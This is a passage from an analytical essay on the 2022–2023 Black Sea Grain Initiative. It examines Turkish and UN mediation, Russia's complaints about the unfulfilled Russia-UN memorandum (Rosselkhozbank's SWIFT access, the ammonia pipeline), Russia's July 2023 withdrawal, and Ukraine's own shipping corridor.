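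In Isachenko's reading, Russia regarded the grain deal itself as disadvantageous but expected Turkey to help it in return, by letting sanctioned goods reach Russia through Turkish traders and by resisting American pressure to enforce the sanctions. If so, the Russia-UN memorandum was only part of what Russia expected in return for the deal. Unlike the UN, Turkey could deliver its part directly, because it controlled its own trade policy.

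*Ripeness obscured*, a journal article on Turkish mediation, calls this approach "transactional", meaning that Turkey mediated to pursue its own interests and used its leverage. Self-interest need not make a mediator less useful. The Program on Negotiation suggests that two or more mediators who stand to gain from a deal may do as well as a single neutral one. Turkey's stake gave it a reason to keep working on the deal when others might have given up.

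The same stake limited how hard Turkey could push because, as Isachenko notes, Turkey also needed Russia. It got about 40 per cent of its imported gas from Russia in 2022, and it relied on Russian cooperation in Syria, which ranked above the Black Sea among its security concerns. Ukrainian experts resented Turkey's closeness to Moscow even while their government treated Turkey as indispensable. In September 2023, after Russia had left the deal, Erdogan travelled to Sochi to ask Putin to revive it, although Putin had been expected to come to Turkey.

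### The suspension of October 2022

The mediators' work faced its hardest test three months into the deal. Early on 29 October 2022, drones struck Russian warships at Sevastopol, the Black Sea Fleet's base in occupied Crimea. Russia blamed Ukraine and suspended its part in the grain deal for an unspecified period. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) noted that Russia then asked for a UN Security Council meeting.

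Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Council on 31 October that the damaged ships had been guarding the humanitarian corridor. He said data from one drone placed its starting point inside the corridor's security zone, so a civilian ship chartered by Ukraine or its Western backers might have launched it. He concluded that Russia could no longer guarantee the safety of the grain ships. The United Nations' *Russian Federation's Suspension of Participation in Black Sea Grain Initiative Risks Impacting Global Food Prices* sets out his argument and Griffiths's reply.

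Griffiths said no grain ship had been in the corridor on the night of the attack, and that anyone could check this on public tracking websites. Military vessels had no part in the operation and had to stay at least 10 nautical miles from the cargo ships, so the damaged warships could not have been escorts under the deal. When no grain ship was passing, the corridor was "just lines on a chart" with no special status. He offered to have the JCC investigate. The UN's account is stronger because Griffiths pointed to records that Russia's own staff at the JCC shared, while Nebenzia had raised only a possibility.

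Griffiths, a lawyer, also argued that Russia had not withdrawn and so was still bound by its promise not to attack the ships, according to iNFOnews. But Nebenzia said that the deal could not operate without Russia and that decisions made in its absence did not bind it. DW's *Ukraine grain deal* reported that the Russian Defence Ministry called the movement of ships through the corridor "unacceptable".

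Ships kept sailing after Russia suspended its participation. On 31 October, twelve left Ukrainian ports, one of them carrying 30,000 tonnes of World Food Programme wheat for Ethiopia, and two went in. UN and Turkish inspectors carried out 46 inspections that day without their Russian colleagues. Three more ships left on 1 November with 84,490 tonnes, according to *Black Sea grain deal shipments on hold Wednesday, following Russia suspension* (2022), from UNRIC, the UN's information centre in Brussels.

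The UN was careful not to present this as a new arrangement that excluded Russia. It called the sailings a "temporary and extraordinary measure", told the Russian delegation about them and promised to share the inspection reports. The Russians reportedly stayed in the JCC's building. The Ukrainian, Turkish and UN delegations then agreed that no ship would move on 2 November.

Turkey and the UN pushed ahead over Russia's objections for two days before that pause, which complicates a popular account of Russia's return. Euromaidan Press' *Russia resumes Ukraine grain-export deal in abrupt reversal* (2022), relaying Bloomberg, described Moscow as changing course after they pushed ahead. The sailings showed that Russia could not stop the trade with an announcement, and the pause let Russia return without another convoy defying it.

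Meanwhile Erdogan called Putin, and Akar spoke to Shoigu on 1 November. On 2 November Shoigu called Akar to say that shipments could resume at noon. Each government then described the terms differently.

- **Russia** said that it had received written guarantees from Ukraine, with help from the UN and Turkey, that neither the corridor nor the three ports would serve military operations against it. The Defence Ministry's statement, in Interfax's *Russia resuming participation in Black Sea Grain Initiative* (2022), called them sufficient "for now".
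- **Ukraine** said that it had promised nothing new. Its Foreign Ministry spokesman, Oleg Nikolenko, said that Ukraine had never used the corridor for military purposes and had no plans to, as Hunder and Polityuk (2022), in *Kyiv says it made no new commitments to Russia beyond terms of grain deal*, reported.
- **Turkey** added that African countries would get priority, which answered a Russian complaint that richer countries were receiving most of the grain. Erdogan gave this account in DW's *Ukraine updates*.

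Russia and Ukraine could both be telling the truth. Moscow quoted one passage of the guarantee, which commits Ukraine to using the corridor only in accordance with the grain deal and the JCC's rules (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Russian Defence Ministry announces resumption of grain deal*, 2022). Ukraine had already accepted that in July. Russia's summary also included the ports, which the quoted passage does not mention. On this evidence, Ukraine repeated its July promise in writing, and Russia presented it at home as a concession.

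Nikolenko credited Guterres and Erdogan with finding "words that Putin understood", and said that they had spoken from a position of strength. According to a blog post from the Kennan Institute, an American research centre on the region, Turkey had shown real influence over Moscow, but Russia had also shown that it would drop the deal whenever it wanted and that it could push up world wheat prices with very little effort. Wheat futures rose 6 per cent on the day of the Council meeting.

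Russia's alternatives in those few days were poor. To stop the ships, it would have had to threaten or attack vessels that had Turkey's open support and carried inspected food, some of it aid. The first renewal was also less than three weeks away, and Russia could bargain over its terms only from inside the deal. The mediators gave Russia an easy way back when it had reasons to take one. The same mediators tried again in July 2023, but Russia did not return.

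### Was the conflict ripe?

Diplomats often say that a conflict must be "ripe" before anyone can settle it. In the standard version of this idea, from *Ripeness* (Zartman, 2000), each side must believe that it is in a mutually hurting stalemate, a painful deadlock that it cannot escape by escalating. Each must also believe that a negotiated way out is possible. Ripeness depends on what the leaders perceive, so a stalemate that only outsiders can see does not qualify. For Zartman, ripeness is necessary for serious negotiations to begin, but it does not guarantee that they will succeed.

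Harland's evidence that the grain issue was unripe is an anecdote. About seven weeks into the war, he told a senior Ukrainian official that a deal with Russia might let Ukraine export its grain, and the official laughed. The official laughed again when Harland said that both sides could gain, but he soon became an important supporter of the idea. Gorman met similar disbelief in Odesa.

Harland amends Zartman's theory rather than rejecting it. He compares ripeness to a mosaic in which a few tiles can be ripe when the whole picture is not. This amendment is sensible, and it fits the theory better than Harland suggests, because Zartman was explaining how talks to resolve a conflict begin, and nobody in Istanbul was trying to resolve the war. Zartman also recognised that governments sometimes negotiate as "a sop to external pressure", which is part of why Russia negotiated.

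Even on the single issue of grain, it is hard to find a mutually hurting stalemate. The blockade was hurting Ukraine badly. Russia lost some goodwill abroad, but its navy could have kept the ports shut for longer. Zartman's "mutually enticing opportunity" fits better. In that situation, an attractive outcome draws the parties into a deal without much pain pushing them. He found few real examples, but he described how a mediator can create one by enlarging the stakes until both sides want a share. The Russia-UN memorandum did this for Moscow, which had little to gain from grain alone.

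Harland's other supposed rule is equidistance, the idea that a deal should lie roughly midway between the two sides' interests. The grain deal did not. Ukraine got safe passage for exports worth billions, while Russia got promises about its own trade that, as Harland concedes, "were never really delivered on". He pictures the bargain as a hanging mobile in which unlike weights balance. Russia's largest weight was its wish for support in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, and easier exports were a smaller one. He adds that Russia needed a way to save face if it was going to back down.

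The image helps explain how the parties could sign such a lopsided deal, but it also suggests a weakness. Zartman warned that parties will reconsider and drop out if they stop seeing the advantages of a deal. Ukraine gained from every ship, while much of Russia's reward was goodwill, which it had largely collected by signing, and export relief, which it said never came.

### Whether the mediators only wrote it down

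A sceptic can accept this history and still doubt that Turkey and the UN achieved much as mediators, because both governments had strong motives and were ready to make a deal. Ukraine needed the money and the storage space. Russia had grain and fertilizer exports worth 11 billion dollars, officials with financial ties to farming, and banks that wanted their assets unfrozen. The *Christian Science Monitor*, quoted by the Program on Negotiation, wrote that the deal gave each side "things they desperately wanted".

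The objection is weak because Russia and Ukraine did not want the same bargain. By June, Turkey and Russia had a plan that met Russia's wishes on the mines, but it failed because Ukraine could not accept the risk. Somebody had to find a way for ships to pass while the mines stayed in place. The two countries also would not sign a document together, and they could not complete the deal on their own. Among other things, Russia wanted an American licence and assurances to shipping companies that they could lawfully carry Russian fertilizer, neither of which Ukraine could provide.

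A mathematical model of disputes by Horner, Morelli and Squintani offers some support for the mediators' case. It compares an arbitrator, who can enforce a settlement, with a mediator, who can only propose settlements that both sides will choose to keep. In the model, a mediator who handles information well can prevent conflict as effectively as an arbitrator. Each side hides what it would really accept, but a trusted mediator can use what both reveal to recommend terms that neither could safely propose. On this account, the UN and Turkey could be useful even though they had no power to enforce anything.

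However, a mediated settlement has to be one that each side prefers to keep, and Russia preferred to keep the grain deal for only a year. Turkey had also hosted talks between Russia and Ukraine in March 2022, which failed because neither side then saw a peace that it preferred to fighting. The mediators contributed a lot by turning a possible overlap of interests on grain into a working arrangement, but they could not create that overlap or maintain it once Russia changed its mind.

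Research on other conflicts suggests this is a common pattern. In *Agreement without peace?*, Beardsley (2008) tested how mediation affected international crises from 1918 to 2001. Mediation helped the parties find terms that satisfied them both in the short run, but in the long run it could leave them with a less durable agreement than one they would have reached by themselves. A mediator adds artificial incentives, such as rewards for signing or pressure not to walk away. As the mediator's influence fades and the parties' demands change, the parties are left with terms they would not have chosen on their own. In a later book, *The mediation dilemma*, Beardsley adds that mediated parties may formally agree to concessions they cannot sustain.

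The kind of influence a mediator has seems to matter. Peace Science Digest's *Types of mediator leverage and the strength of peace agreements* summarises research by Reid (2015) on civil wars, which separates a mediator's material power from the credibility that comes from knowing the parties and having long ties to them. Material power was best at getting agreements signed, but agreements brokered by a credible mediator lasted more than twice as long as those without one. Turkey had both kinds of influence over Russia and Ukraine, so Reid's finding does not by itself explain why the grain deal ended after a year. The finding also comes from agreements meant to end civil wars, which the grain deal was not.

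Beardsley's comparison also needs some care, because he measures mediated agreements against those the parties would have reached alone, and in July 2022 Russia and Ukraine were not going to reach one alone. The alternative to a fragile deal was a closed sea for at least some months longer. His mechanism still describes the collapse of 2023 rather well. The UN had added the memorandum as an outside incentive, and Russia complained that it had turned out to be worth almost nothing.

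## Russia's case: its half of the bargain was not delivered

The Russian government complained that only Ukraine's half of the two-part Istanbul package worked. "If a package is half fulfilled, then the question about its extension becomes difficult," Lavrov said in March 2023 (S&P Global, 2023). Nebenzia told the Security Council the same month that the Russia-UN memorandum was not working at all, according to the state news agency TASS. By 13 July Putin was calling the arrangement "a one-goal game" in which Russia had received "absolutely nothing", according to Interfax's *Not one point relating to Russian interests in grain deal implemented*.

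Russia began complaining in September 2022, about six weeks after the signing, according to *Is This the End of the Road for the Ukraine Grain Deal?* (Prokopenko, 2023). In public, it objected that the grain was not reaching the poorest countries, although the deal had never specified where the grain should go. It pressed its economic demands more quietly that autumn. *How the Ukraine Grain Deal Went From Boon to Burden* (Prokopenko, 2023) lists these as the release of Russian fertilizer stuck in European ports, the restart of the ammonia pipeline and an end to sanctions on Rosselkhozbank, the Russian Agricultural Bank.

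The Foreign Ministry's five demands of March 2023 all depended on somebody other than the UN.

| Demand | Who could grant it |
|---|---|
| Reconnect Rosselkhozbank to SWIFT | The EU, which had cut it off |
| Reopen the Togliatti-Odesa ammonia pipeline | Ukraine, which the pipeline crosses |
| Resume supplies of farm machinery, parts and maintenance | Western governments and manufacturers |
| Lift restrictions on insurance and access to ports | Insurers, port authorities and the EU |
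| Unfreeze the assets of food and fertilizer companies | National authorities in the EU |

Russia emphasized the bank and the pipeline most, Reuters reported in *Russia signals end to Black Sea grain deal in July* (Cyprus Mail, 2023). Two weeks before the deadline, the Russian Foreign Ministry wrote in its *Press release on the Istanbul agreements* (2023) that the bank, the pipeline and the spare parts no longer seemed to be on the agenda. It expected no progress on insurance or frozen assets either, and concluded that there were "no grounds" for extending the deal.

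### What the UN obtained

Banks, insurers and shipping companies were nervous about handling even exempt Russian cargoes, so Grynspan's task team asked governments to state the exemptions explicitly. UNCTAD keeps a dated list of the results. After the American licence of July 2022, Britain issued two licences in November and the EU added an exemption in December. In May and June 2023 the EU made it easier for food traders controlled by a sanctioned person to keep operating behind a "firewall" that shuts that person out of the business.

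American licences matter outside the United States because American sanctions can reach foreign companies. The United Nations' *Note to correspondents on the agreements to facilitate exports of agricultural products* (30 June 2023) reported that companies consistently credited the American and British licences with helping to unblock trade outside Europe. The UN was still working on banking, insurance, and routes for fertilizer and ammonia.

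The UN and Russian accounts of the frozen assets overlap more than their language suggests. Guterres told Putin in a letter that the UN had helped release over 70 per cent of the assets on a list Russia supplied in November 2022; UNifeed's *UN / GUTERRES BLACK SEA INITIATIVE* (2023) quotes the letter. In its exit statement of 17 July, the Russian Foreign Ministry called foreign assets "completely blocked", but a few lines later it complained that the money the West had partly unblocked had gone to repay loans and to pay for donated fertilizer. The complaint may be fair, but in making it the ministry conceded that some of the money had moved.

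The ministry also described spare parts as "completely blocked". Two days later Putin told his ministers that fertilizer makers were paying 40 per cent more for imported parts, so some parts must have been getting through. Lavrov thought insurance costs had risen about fourfold, while the United Nations claimed that the memorandum had helped lower freight and insurance rates. They could both be right if rates had fallen from a wartime peak but were still far above their old level. Insurers had reason to charge more for voyages into a war zone, regardless of what the sanctions allowed.

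American officials rejected the whole complaint. "Simply put, sanctions are not the issue," the US ambassador to the UN, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the Security Council in March (VOA 2023). This was largely correct as a description of the law, but in practice many Western companies avoided lawful business with Russia. Prokopenko explains that most big Russian grain and fertilizer producers are linked to the state or have sanctioned people in their management, and that foreign firms feared payment trouble and further sanctions. Wiśniewska's OSW commentary, *Russia is weaponising food*, adds that firms left out of concern for their reputations.

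Russia had a reasonable argument, since the memorandum covered more than sanctions. But a government that can lift sanctions can still only encourage a bank to take on a customer it doesn't want.

### Rosselkhozbank and SWIFT

In June 2022, the EU cut Rosselkhozbank, the state bank that serves Russian farming, off from SWIFT. SWIFT carries only messages, so a bank outside the network can still do international business, but more slowly and at a higher cost. The cutoff came the month before the Istanbul signing, so Russia knew about the problem when it signed.

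Russian grain traders had other banks to use. Wiśniewska counts eight Russian banks that sanctions had removed from SWIFT and about 300 Russian financial institutions that still had access. Prokopenko reports that even Rosselkhozbank could keep its accounts with EU banks if it communicated by email or fax. The bank was politically well connected, since Dmitry Patrushev, the agriculture minister and a son of the secretary of Russia's Security Council, chaired its supervisory board. Wiśniewska expected that if the EU conceded on Rosselkhozbank, Moscow would ask for the same for VTB next, a larger state bank that was also active in farming.

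The UN tried to find ways around the sanction, and one of them, through the American bank JP Morgan, worked for a few months. In April 2023 the bank processed one dollar payment for a grain sale, with special permission from the US Treasury. A source who knew of the transaction called it "very limited and highly monitored" in *US allowed JPMorgan payment route for Russian grain export*, a Reuters report carried by Hellenic Shipping News. In May the UN and Rosselkhozbank were preparing about 40 more payments, according to a document described in Japan Today's *JPMorgan could process another 40 Russian grain export payments*. Lavrov was unimpressed, saying that one bank had "kindly consented to finance one operation", and Russian sources pointed out that the channel could close at any time.

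JP Morgan closed the channel on 2 August 2023, according to Zakharova, quoted by VOA. *US urged JPMorgan to be patient* (Psaledakis and Pamuk, 2023) reports that James O'Brien, the US State Department's sanctions coordinator, said that Washington had urged the bank to be patient and that the bank had made a "completely commercial decision". It also reports that a person familiar with the bank's thinking said the bank had joined because the US government asked, not to make money. The Russians had been right that the channel was fragile, but it closed two weeks after Russia left the grain deal, when JP Morgan's main reason for running it had gone.

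On 11 July, six days before the deadline, Guterres wrote to Putin with another proposal. Sources told Reuters that he asked Russia to let the grain deal continue for several months while the EU connected a subsidiary of Rosselkhozbank to SWIFT (Maritime Professional, *UN Asks Putin to Extend Black Sea Grain Deal*). Guterres wrote that he had worked this out with the European Commission and that it needed no change to existing EU rules. Avoiding a rule change was the proposal's main attraction, because an EU spokesperson had already ruled out reinstating Russian banks.

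Putin said on 13 July that he had not seen the letter. He told an interviewer that he would extend the deal "exactly at the moment when the promises given to us are fulfilled", according to Interfax's *Russia will prolong grain deal when earlier promises are fulfilled*. On 17 July the Foreign Ministry called the subsidiary plan "infeasible and unviable". The next day it ruled out every alternative to reconnecting the bank directly, including the "marginal channel" through JP Morgan and a planned payment platform with the African Export-Import Bank. The ministry also accused Guterres of breaking diplomatic custom by publishing his letter, according to its text in TASS's *UN Secretariat has 90 days to normalize Russian argriculture exports*.

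Guterres tried again on 28 August with a more detailed letter to Lavrov. *Russian Agricultural Bank could have SWIFT access within 30 days* (Nichols, 2023) describes the proposal. Rosselkhozbank's subsidiary in Luxembourg, RSHB Capital, would apply to join SWIFT, exchange messages with foreign banks and relay them to Moscow over SPFS, Russia's own messaging system. SWIFT had confirmed that the subsidiary was eligible and that the process could take as little as 30 days. Guterres also offered an insurance scheme with Lloyd's of London, which he thought could be ready in four to six weeks, and further help with frozen assets and European ports.

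Euromaidan Press (2023) relayed a report in the German newspaper *Bild* that Kyiv called these terms an "incredible insult". Moscow called them "a new dose of promises". Free Malaysia Today's *Russia reiterates grain deal demands, rejects UN bank proposal* (2023) reports that Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov insisted on 9 September that the agreements required SWIFT to admit Rosselkhozbank itself, not a subsidiary. The memorandum mentions neither SWIFT nor Rosselkhozbank.

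Peskov also said the deal would resume as soon as the West met Russia's conditions, "but not vice versa". In July, Guterres had instead asked Russia to keep the grain moving while the EU did its part. By August he had come much closer to the order Peskov wanted, writing that the UN was ready to start at once on the understanding that carrying out the measures would lead to Russia's return. Russia could have waited 30 days to see whether the subsidiary worked, but its Foreign Ministry objected that the UN wanted a guarantee in exchange.

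### The ammonia pipeline

Ammonia is the raw material for nitrogen fertilizer. Before the invasion, more than 2 million tonnes a year, about half of Russia's ammonia exports, travelled by pipeline from Togliatti to the Odesa region. The pipeline is 2,471 kilometres long, with 1,031 kilometres in Ukraine, according to CEOBS's *Togliatti-Odesa ammonia pipeline*, an entry in a database of environmental damage from the war. It stopped operating on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded, because it might be damaged rather than because of Western sanctions.

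Ukraine wanted something in return for reopening the ammonia pipeline. In March 2023, Prokopenko wrote, its main condition was an exchange of all prisoners of war, which Russia refused. By May, a Ukrainian government source was telling Reuters that Kyiv would consider allowing ammonia transit if the grain deal covered more ports and more kinds of cargo. Guterres had proposed a similar trade on 24 April, which the Russian Foreign Ministry later described as an attempt to bargain for extra benefits. According to CEOBS, Ukraine held back because reopening the pipeline would have earned Russia an estimated 2.4 billion dollars a year and strengthened its position in any peace talks, and because an ammonia leak in a war zone is dangerous.

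On 5 June 2023 the pipeline broke near the village of Masyutivka, on the front line in the Kharkiv region. Moscow blamed Ukrainian saboteurs. According to the BBC's *Ukraine war*, Zelensky said the likely cause was Russian shelling in a "grey zone" between the two armies. Daily Sabah noted that neither side produced evidence. CEOBS attributes the damage to shelling without saying who fired. The satellite images it studied suggest that ammonia escaped between 6 and 13 June, but they are too coarse to show the break, and no independent inspector could reach the site.

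Zakharova estimated that repairs would take one to three months. Russia's industry minister, Denis Manturov, said that Moscow had no access to the damaged section. With the two armies fighting over the area, nobody could have met this demand by 17 July, even if Kyiv had agreed to it the day after the blast. The Kremlin still kept it on the list. Russia was also building a replacement, an export terminal at Taman, near the Kerch Strait, that could handle 2 million tonnes of ammonia a year. It planned to open the terminal at the end of 2023, but CEOBS found that Russian officials were still only considering that route in 2024.

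### What Russia managed to export

On 7 July 2023, ten days before Russia left the deal, Patrushev announced that the country had exported 60 million tonnes of grain in the season just ended (McMeekin, 2023, *Russian wheat exports continue at record pace*). That was almost 30 per cent more than in the previous season, according to Wiśniewska. Other evidence supports his figure. Russia had stopped publishing customs data, so the US Department of Agriculture estimated exports from port loadings and the import records of Russia's customers. Trego (2023), in *Russia Grain and Oilseed Exports Expand*, used these estimates to forecast record wheat exports of 45 million tonnes, up 36 per cent in a year.

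Trego also found that Russia was holding back its own exports. The government taxed wheat exports, at a rate that peaked at about 146 dollars a tonne in late June 2022, and capped exports in the second half of each season. Russian grain stocks reached a record 26 million tonnes in July 2023, but the 2022 harvest had been 30 per cent larger than the one before it and the quotas were still in force, so the record does not by itself show that sanctions had trapped the grain.

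Putin nevertheless claimed that the deal had cost Russian farmers 1.2 billion dollars, because buyers wanted a discount of 30 to 40 per cent on Russian grain. TASS's *Putin discusses Russia's losses from grain deal and terms for its resumption* reports both figures, but they are inconsistent. Wiśniewska puts Russia's grain export earnings for 2022 at about 12 billion dollars. If that was what remained after a 30 per cent discount on every sale, the loss would have been more than 5 billion. Either the discount was much smaller or it applied to only some of the sales.

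Fertilizer supports Russia's case better. Exports fell by 15 per cent in 2022, to 32 million tonnes, but high prices raised earnings by half, to about 19 billion dollars. By the second quarter of 2023, the volume was back near the 2021 record. Russia also limited these exports with its own quotas, so Western obstacles cannot account for the whole fall. Ammonia exports fared worse because they had lost their main route and had no ready substitute.

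Moscow's best evidence is the difficulty it had giving away a small amount of fertilizer. In September 2022 Russia offered poor countries 262,000 tonnes that were stuck in Latvia, Estonia, Belgium and the Netherlands. By July 2023 only 20,000 tonnes had reached Malawi and 34,000 had reached Kenya, about a fifth of the total. Delivering those two cargoes took most of a year, even though the UN and every Western government supported such shipments in principle and the Russian owner was paying for the transport.

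Harland took much the same view, that grain had never been much of a problem but fertilizer and the financial sanctions were. According to Business Recorder, Patrushev later said that ship shortages and trouble with insurance and payments had hindered grain exports in 2023, a year when Russia's farm exports reached a record of more than $45 billion. The obstacles added cost and delay, but the trade kept growing. Putin's claim of "absolutely nothing" was false. A fairer complaint would have been that the UN got Russia many permissions but very few of the specific things on its list.

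### How the memorandum ended

Russia did not cancel the memorandum when it left the grain deal, and talks with Grynspan's team continued for another two years. The last round was in Geneva on 11 July 2025, eleven days before the three-year term ran out. Kirill Logvinov, a Russian diplomat, had already said in TASS's *Russia-UN memorandum on agricultural exports cannot be extended after July 22* that the text did not allow an extension. He regretted that "substantial efforts" by both teams had not brought the results Russia wanted. He also said that Russia had by then given over 160,000 tonnes of fertilizer to five countries, so the donations had picked up.

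The UN and Russia both gave mild final assessments. In UNCTAD's *Memorandum of Understanding with the Russian Federation* (2025), the UN called the consultations constructive and claimed no particular results. According to Interfax's *Objectives of Russia-UN memorandum on agricultural exports not met in 3 years* (2025), the Russian Foreign Ministry said that none of the five tasks had been "completely addressed" and blamed Western capitals, above all the EU. But it also said that Russian food and fertilizer exports had kept up and had helped to steady world prices. A special bank channel for farm exports was still under discussion. The ministry's wording was much milder than the "absolutely nothing" of two years earlier, although Rosselkhozbank was still cut off from SWIFT and the pipeline was still shut.

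### Why Russia left in July 2023

In its notice of termination, Russia's mission to the UN's shipping agency, the IMO (2023), gave as the formal reason that the other side had not kept its promises to Russia. Outside analysts have suggested other motives. Each explanation implies a different time for Russia to leave and a different response to the UN's last offers.

| Explanation | Expected timing | Expected answer to the last offers |
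|---|---|---|
| Unpaid side payment | A renewal date, once patience ran out | Yes, if the offer solved the practical problem |
| Pressure for wider sanctions relief | When threats stopped producing concessions | No to anything that left the sanction in place |
| Denying Ukraine revenue | Around the harvest, after earlier obstruction | No to any offer |
| Changed military balance | After Ukrainian attacks or advances | Little interest in economic terms, and demands about security |

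Russia's unmet demands explain why it was dissatisfied, but not why it left in July, because the same demands were outstanding in November, March and May, and it renewed each time. Prokopenko thinks Russia's partners made leaving too awkward. Xi Jinping was about to visit Moscow when the March deadline came, and China was the largest buyer of the grain. A few days before that deadline, Turkish customs also stopped clearing goods in transit to Russia, including sanctioned ones, and resumed the day after Russia announced the extension. Turkey gave no explanation, so any link to the renewal is an inference, though a plausible one. The May renewal coincided with Erdogan's re-election campaign.

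Much had changed between May and July. The campaign was over, the pipeline was broken, Ukraine had begun a counteroffensive, a new harvest was coming in, and wheat prices had more than halved in a year. Each explanation fits at least one of these changes, so the timing is weak evidence for any one of them over the others.

One popular version of the military explanation is that Russia left the deal because of an attack on the bridge between Russia and occupied Crimea, but Russia had probably decided to leave before then. The attack killed two people on the morning of 17 July, and Prokopenko wrote that it changed everything after an extension had seemed likely. Erdogan had said on 14 July that he and Putin agreed on an extension, though the Kremlin did not confirm it, as DW's *Erdogan claims Putin agreed to renew Black Sea grain deal* (2023) reported. But Russia had registered no new ships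 under the deal since 27 June, according to *UN Secretary-General wrote a letter to Putin*, from the Ukrainian trade publication UkrAgroConsult. Russia's Foreign Ministry had also written on 4 July that it saw no grounds to continue. Russia had made threats before without acting on them, but this time it had already stopped registering ships.

Russia's gradually worsening military position is harder to dismiss as an explanation for its withdrawal. Prokopenko observes that the Kremlin accepted the deal when its army was doing better and energy profits were high, and expected to use it as leverage over the West. A year later the war was going worse, and Russian officials complained that Ukraine was using the corridor as cover for attacks. Yet when Putin listed his terms for returning on 19 July, they covered banking, parts, insurance, the pipeline, assets and a return to the deal's "humanitarian"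 purpose. They did not include a new security guarantee, which Russia had demanded in October 2022 and would probably have demanded again if safety at sea had been the main problem.

Russia's actions before and after it left the deal are consistent with a wish to deny Ukraine revenue. OSW's *Russia's game with the West* (2023) reports that exports through the corridor had been falling since April because Russian inspectors were obstructing them, and that farm goods made up about 60 per cent of Ukraine's exports in the first half of 2023. It also suggests that Russia wanted to push up the price of its own grain. After leaving the deal, Russia bombed ports and grain stores. But the wish to deny Ukraine revenue had existed from the beginning, and Russia still allowed more than 30 million tonnes to leave. Until the summer of 2023 something else must have outweighed it, most likely the partners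 who wanted the deal to continue.

Russia's response to the last offers looks most like an attempt to win wider sanctions relief. A government that mainly needed a working payment route had good reason to try the Luxembourg subsidiary, especially in August, when Russia had very little to lose by trying it. Moscow insisted on the parent bank and complained that it was getting promises "instead of actual exemptions from sanctions". OSW read the refusal as a test of Western unity. Russia could also have refused for a more innocent reason, because Rosselkhozbank would have depended on a small foreign company that the EU could shut down, and JP Morgan had just shown how quickly such an arrangement could end. That is good reason to distrust the subsidiary, but it does not explain why Russia would not try it first.

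On this evidence, Russia had a real grievance about not receiving its half of the bargain, and used it to seek a larger concession, the formal removal of a sanction. When it did not get that, stopping Ukraine's trade was an acceptable second best. Nobody outside the Kremlin knows how Putin ranked these aims, and specialists have been poor at predicting Russia's decisions about the deal. Five days before the exit, Wiśniewska predicted that Russia would probably stay, for fear of upsetting Turkey and China. Two days after it, Prokopenko expected Russia's dependence on those countries to bring it back.

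### Concessions that belonged to somebody else

Putin said on 19 July that UN staff "sincerely wanted the West to honor its commitments" but could get nothing done, according to Interfax's *Putin says he believes UN sincerely wanted all grain deal provisions*. No Western government had signed the memorandum, so these commitments were hopes that the UN had expressed on the West's behalf.

A mediator can help two countries at war agree on concessions that are theirs to make, but cannot deliver concessions that depend on outsiders. For Rosselkhozbank to receive an ordinary payment through SWIFT, the EU had to allow it, SWIFT had to admit the bank, and foreign banks had to be willing to deal with it. Any of them could refuse without breaking a promise. The pipeline was even harder to secure because that concession was Ukraine's to make, and Ukraine had no reason to give its attacker billions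 of dollars for nothing.

Russia's own conduct made outside parties less willing to cooperate. In September 2023, Guterres said that Russia's bombing of harbours and grain warehouses had made it dramatically harder to win goodwill from other partners, according to Reuters' *UN working on guarantees for Russia to restore grain deal, Moscow skeptical* (2023). Later that month, he told the Security Council that private companies had begun to doubt whether Russia wanted to rejoin the deal.

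Some of this was avoidable. The US Treasury published its licence before the signing, so Russia could read it before committing itself. The mediators might have tried to settle the bank's access before the signing too, although in July 2022 the EU had only just cut it off, and waiting for an EU decision could have made Ukraine miss the shipping season. They could more easily have agreed on how to tell when a task was finished. Guterres did not ask Moscow for a list of specific frozen accounts and an agreed benchmark until August 2023, thirteen months after the signing. Until then, the UN could count the unfreezing of 70 per cent of the assets as a success while Russia considered the whole task a failure.

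In September Guterres proposed "a system of mutual guarantee" to assure both that Russia would overcome its remaining export problems and that the grain deal would resume. The UN by itself could not guarantee either outcome.

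## Ukraine's case: military strength kept the sea open, not Russian consent

Ships were already leaving Odesa without Russia's permission when Guterres proposed his system of guarantees in September 2023. Zelensky had said on 17 July, the day the grain deal ended, that Ukraine should keep exporting without Russia, and a month later it began doing so.

Kyiv and its supporters conclude that Ukraine needed Russian consent only while it was weak at sea. The grain deal let Russia, which had closed Ukraine's ports, help decide which of them reopened, what they could ship and how fast. Russian inspectors could slow the traffic, and Moscow could threaten to end the deal every few months. Ukraine then drove the Russian fleet away from its coast and began shipping without Russia's consent. By December 2023 it was exporting more food by sea than in the deal's best month, along with iron ore and steel,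 which the deal had never covered.

Ukraine's military successes helped bring about the deal itself. Ukraine sank the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, in April 2022. That summer it retook Snake Island, off the mouth of the Danube, which Russian troops left on 30 June, three weeks before the deal was signed in Istanbul. An article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, argues that these two losses denied Russia control of the Black Sea. Ukraine's strength at sea in 2022 improved its bargaining position, but it still needed a deal, and no grain ship sailed until Russia agreed.

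### The summer of 2023

After leaving the deal, Russia attacked Ukraine's ports from the air. Strikes on Odesa destroyed 60,000 tonnes of grain. Russia then attacked the Danube ports, hitting Reni on 24 July and Izmail on 2 August. Kubrakov said the Izmail strike damaged almost 40,000 tonnes of grain, and by late August he put the total loss at 270,000 tonnes. That was about a tenth of what the deal had moved in an average month, so the damage to terminals and to shipowners' confidence probably mattered more than the lost grain.

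Both governments also threatened merchant ships. Ukraine responded to Russia's 19 July warning the next day by issuing much the same warning about vessels bound for Russian ports.

In a letter that the IMO circulated that week, Ukraine announced a temporary route through its coastal waters to Romania's. The Ukrainian navy opened the route on 10 August and warned that mines and Russian attacks were still a danger. The *Joseph Schulte*, a container ship stuck in Odesa since February 2022, left on 16 August and reached Istanbul two days later.

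Getting trapped ships out was easier than persuading owners to send others in, because the trapped ships' owners were losing money every day the ships stayed. No owner sent a ship in until 16 September, when the *Resilient Africa* and the *Aroyat* arrived at Chornomorsk to load wheat.

### How the Ukrainian corridor worked

Ships on the Ukrainian corridor kept close to the shore, then passed through the waters of Romania, Bulgaria and Turkey, all members of NATO. The first stretch was shallow, which made it awkward for submarines, and it lay within range of Ukraine's coastal missiles. To stop a grain carrier, a Russian warship would have had to come close enough for Ukraine to sink it.

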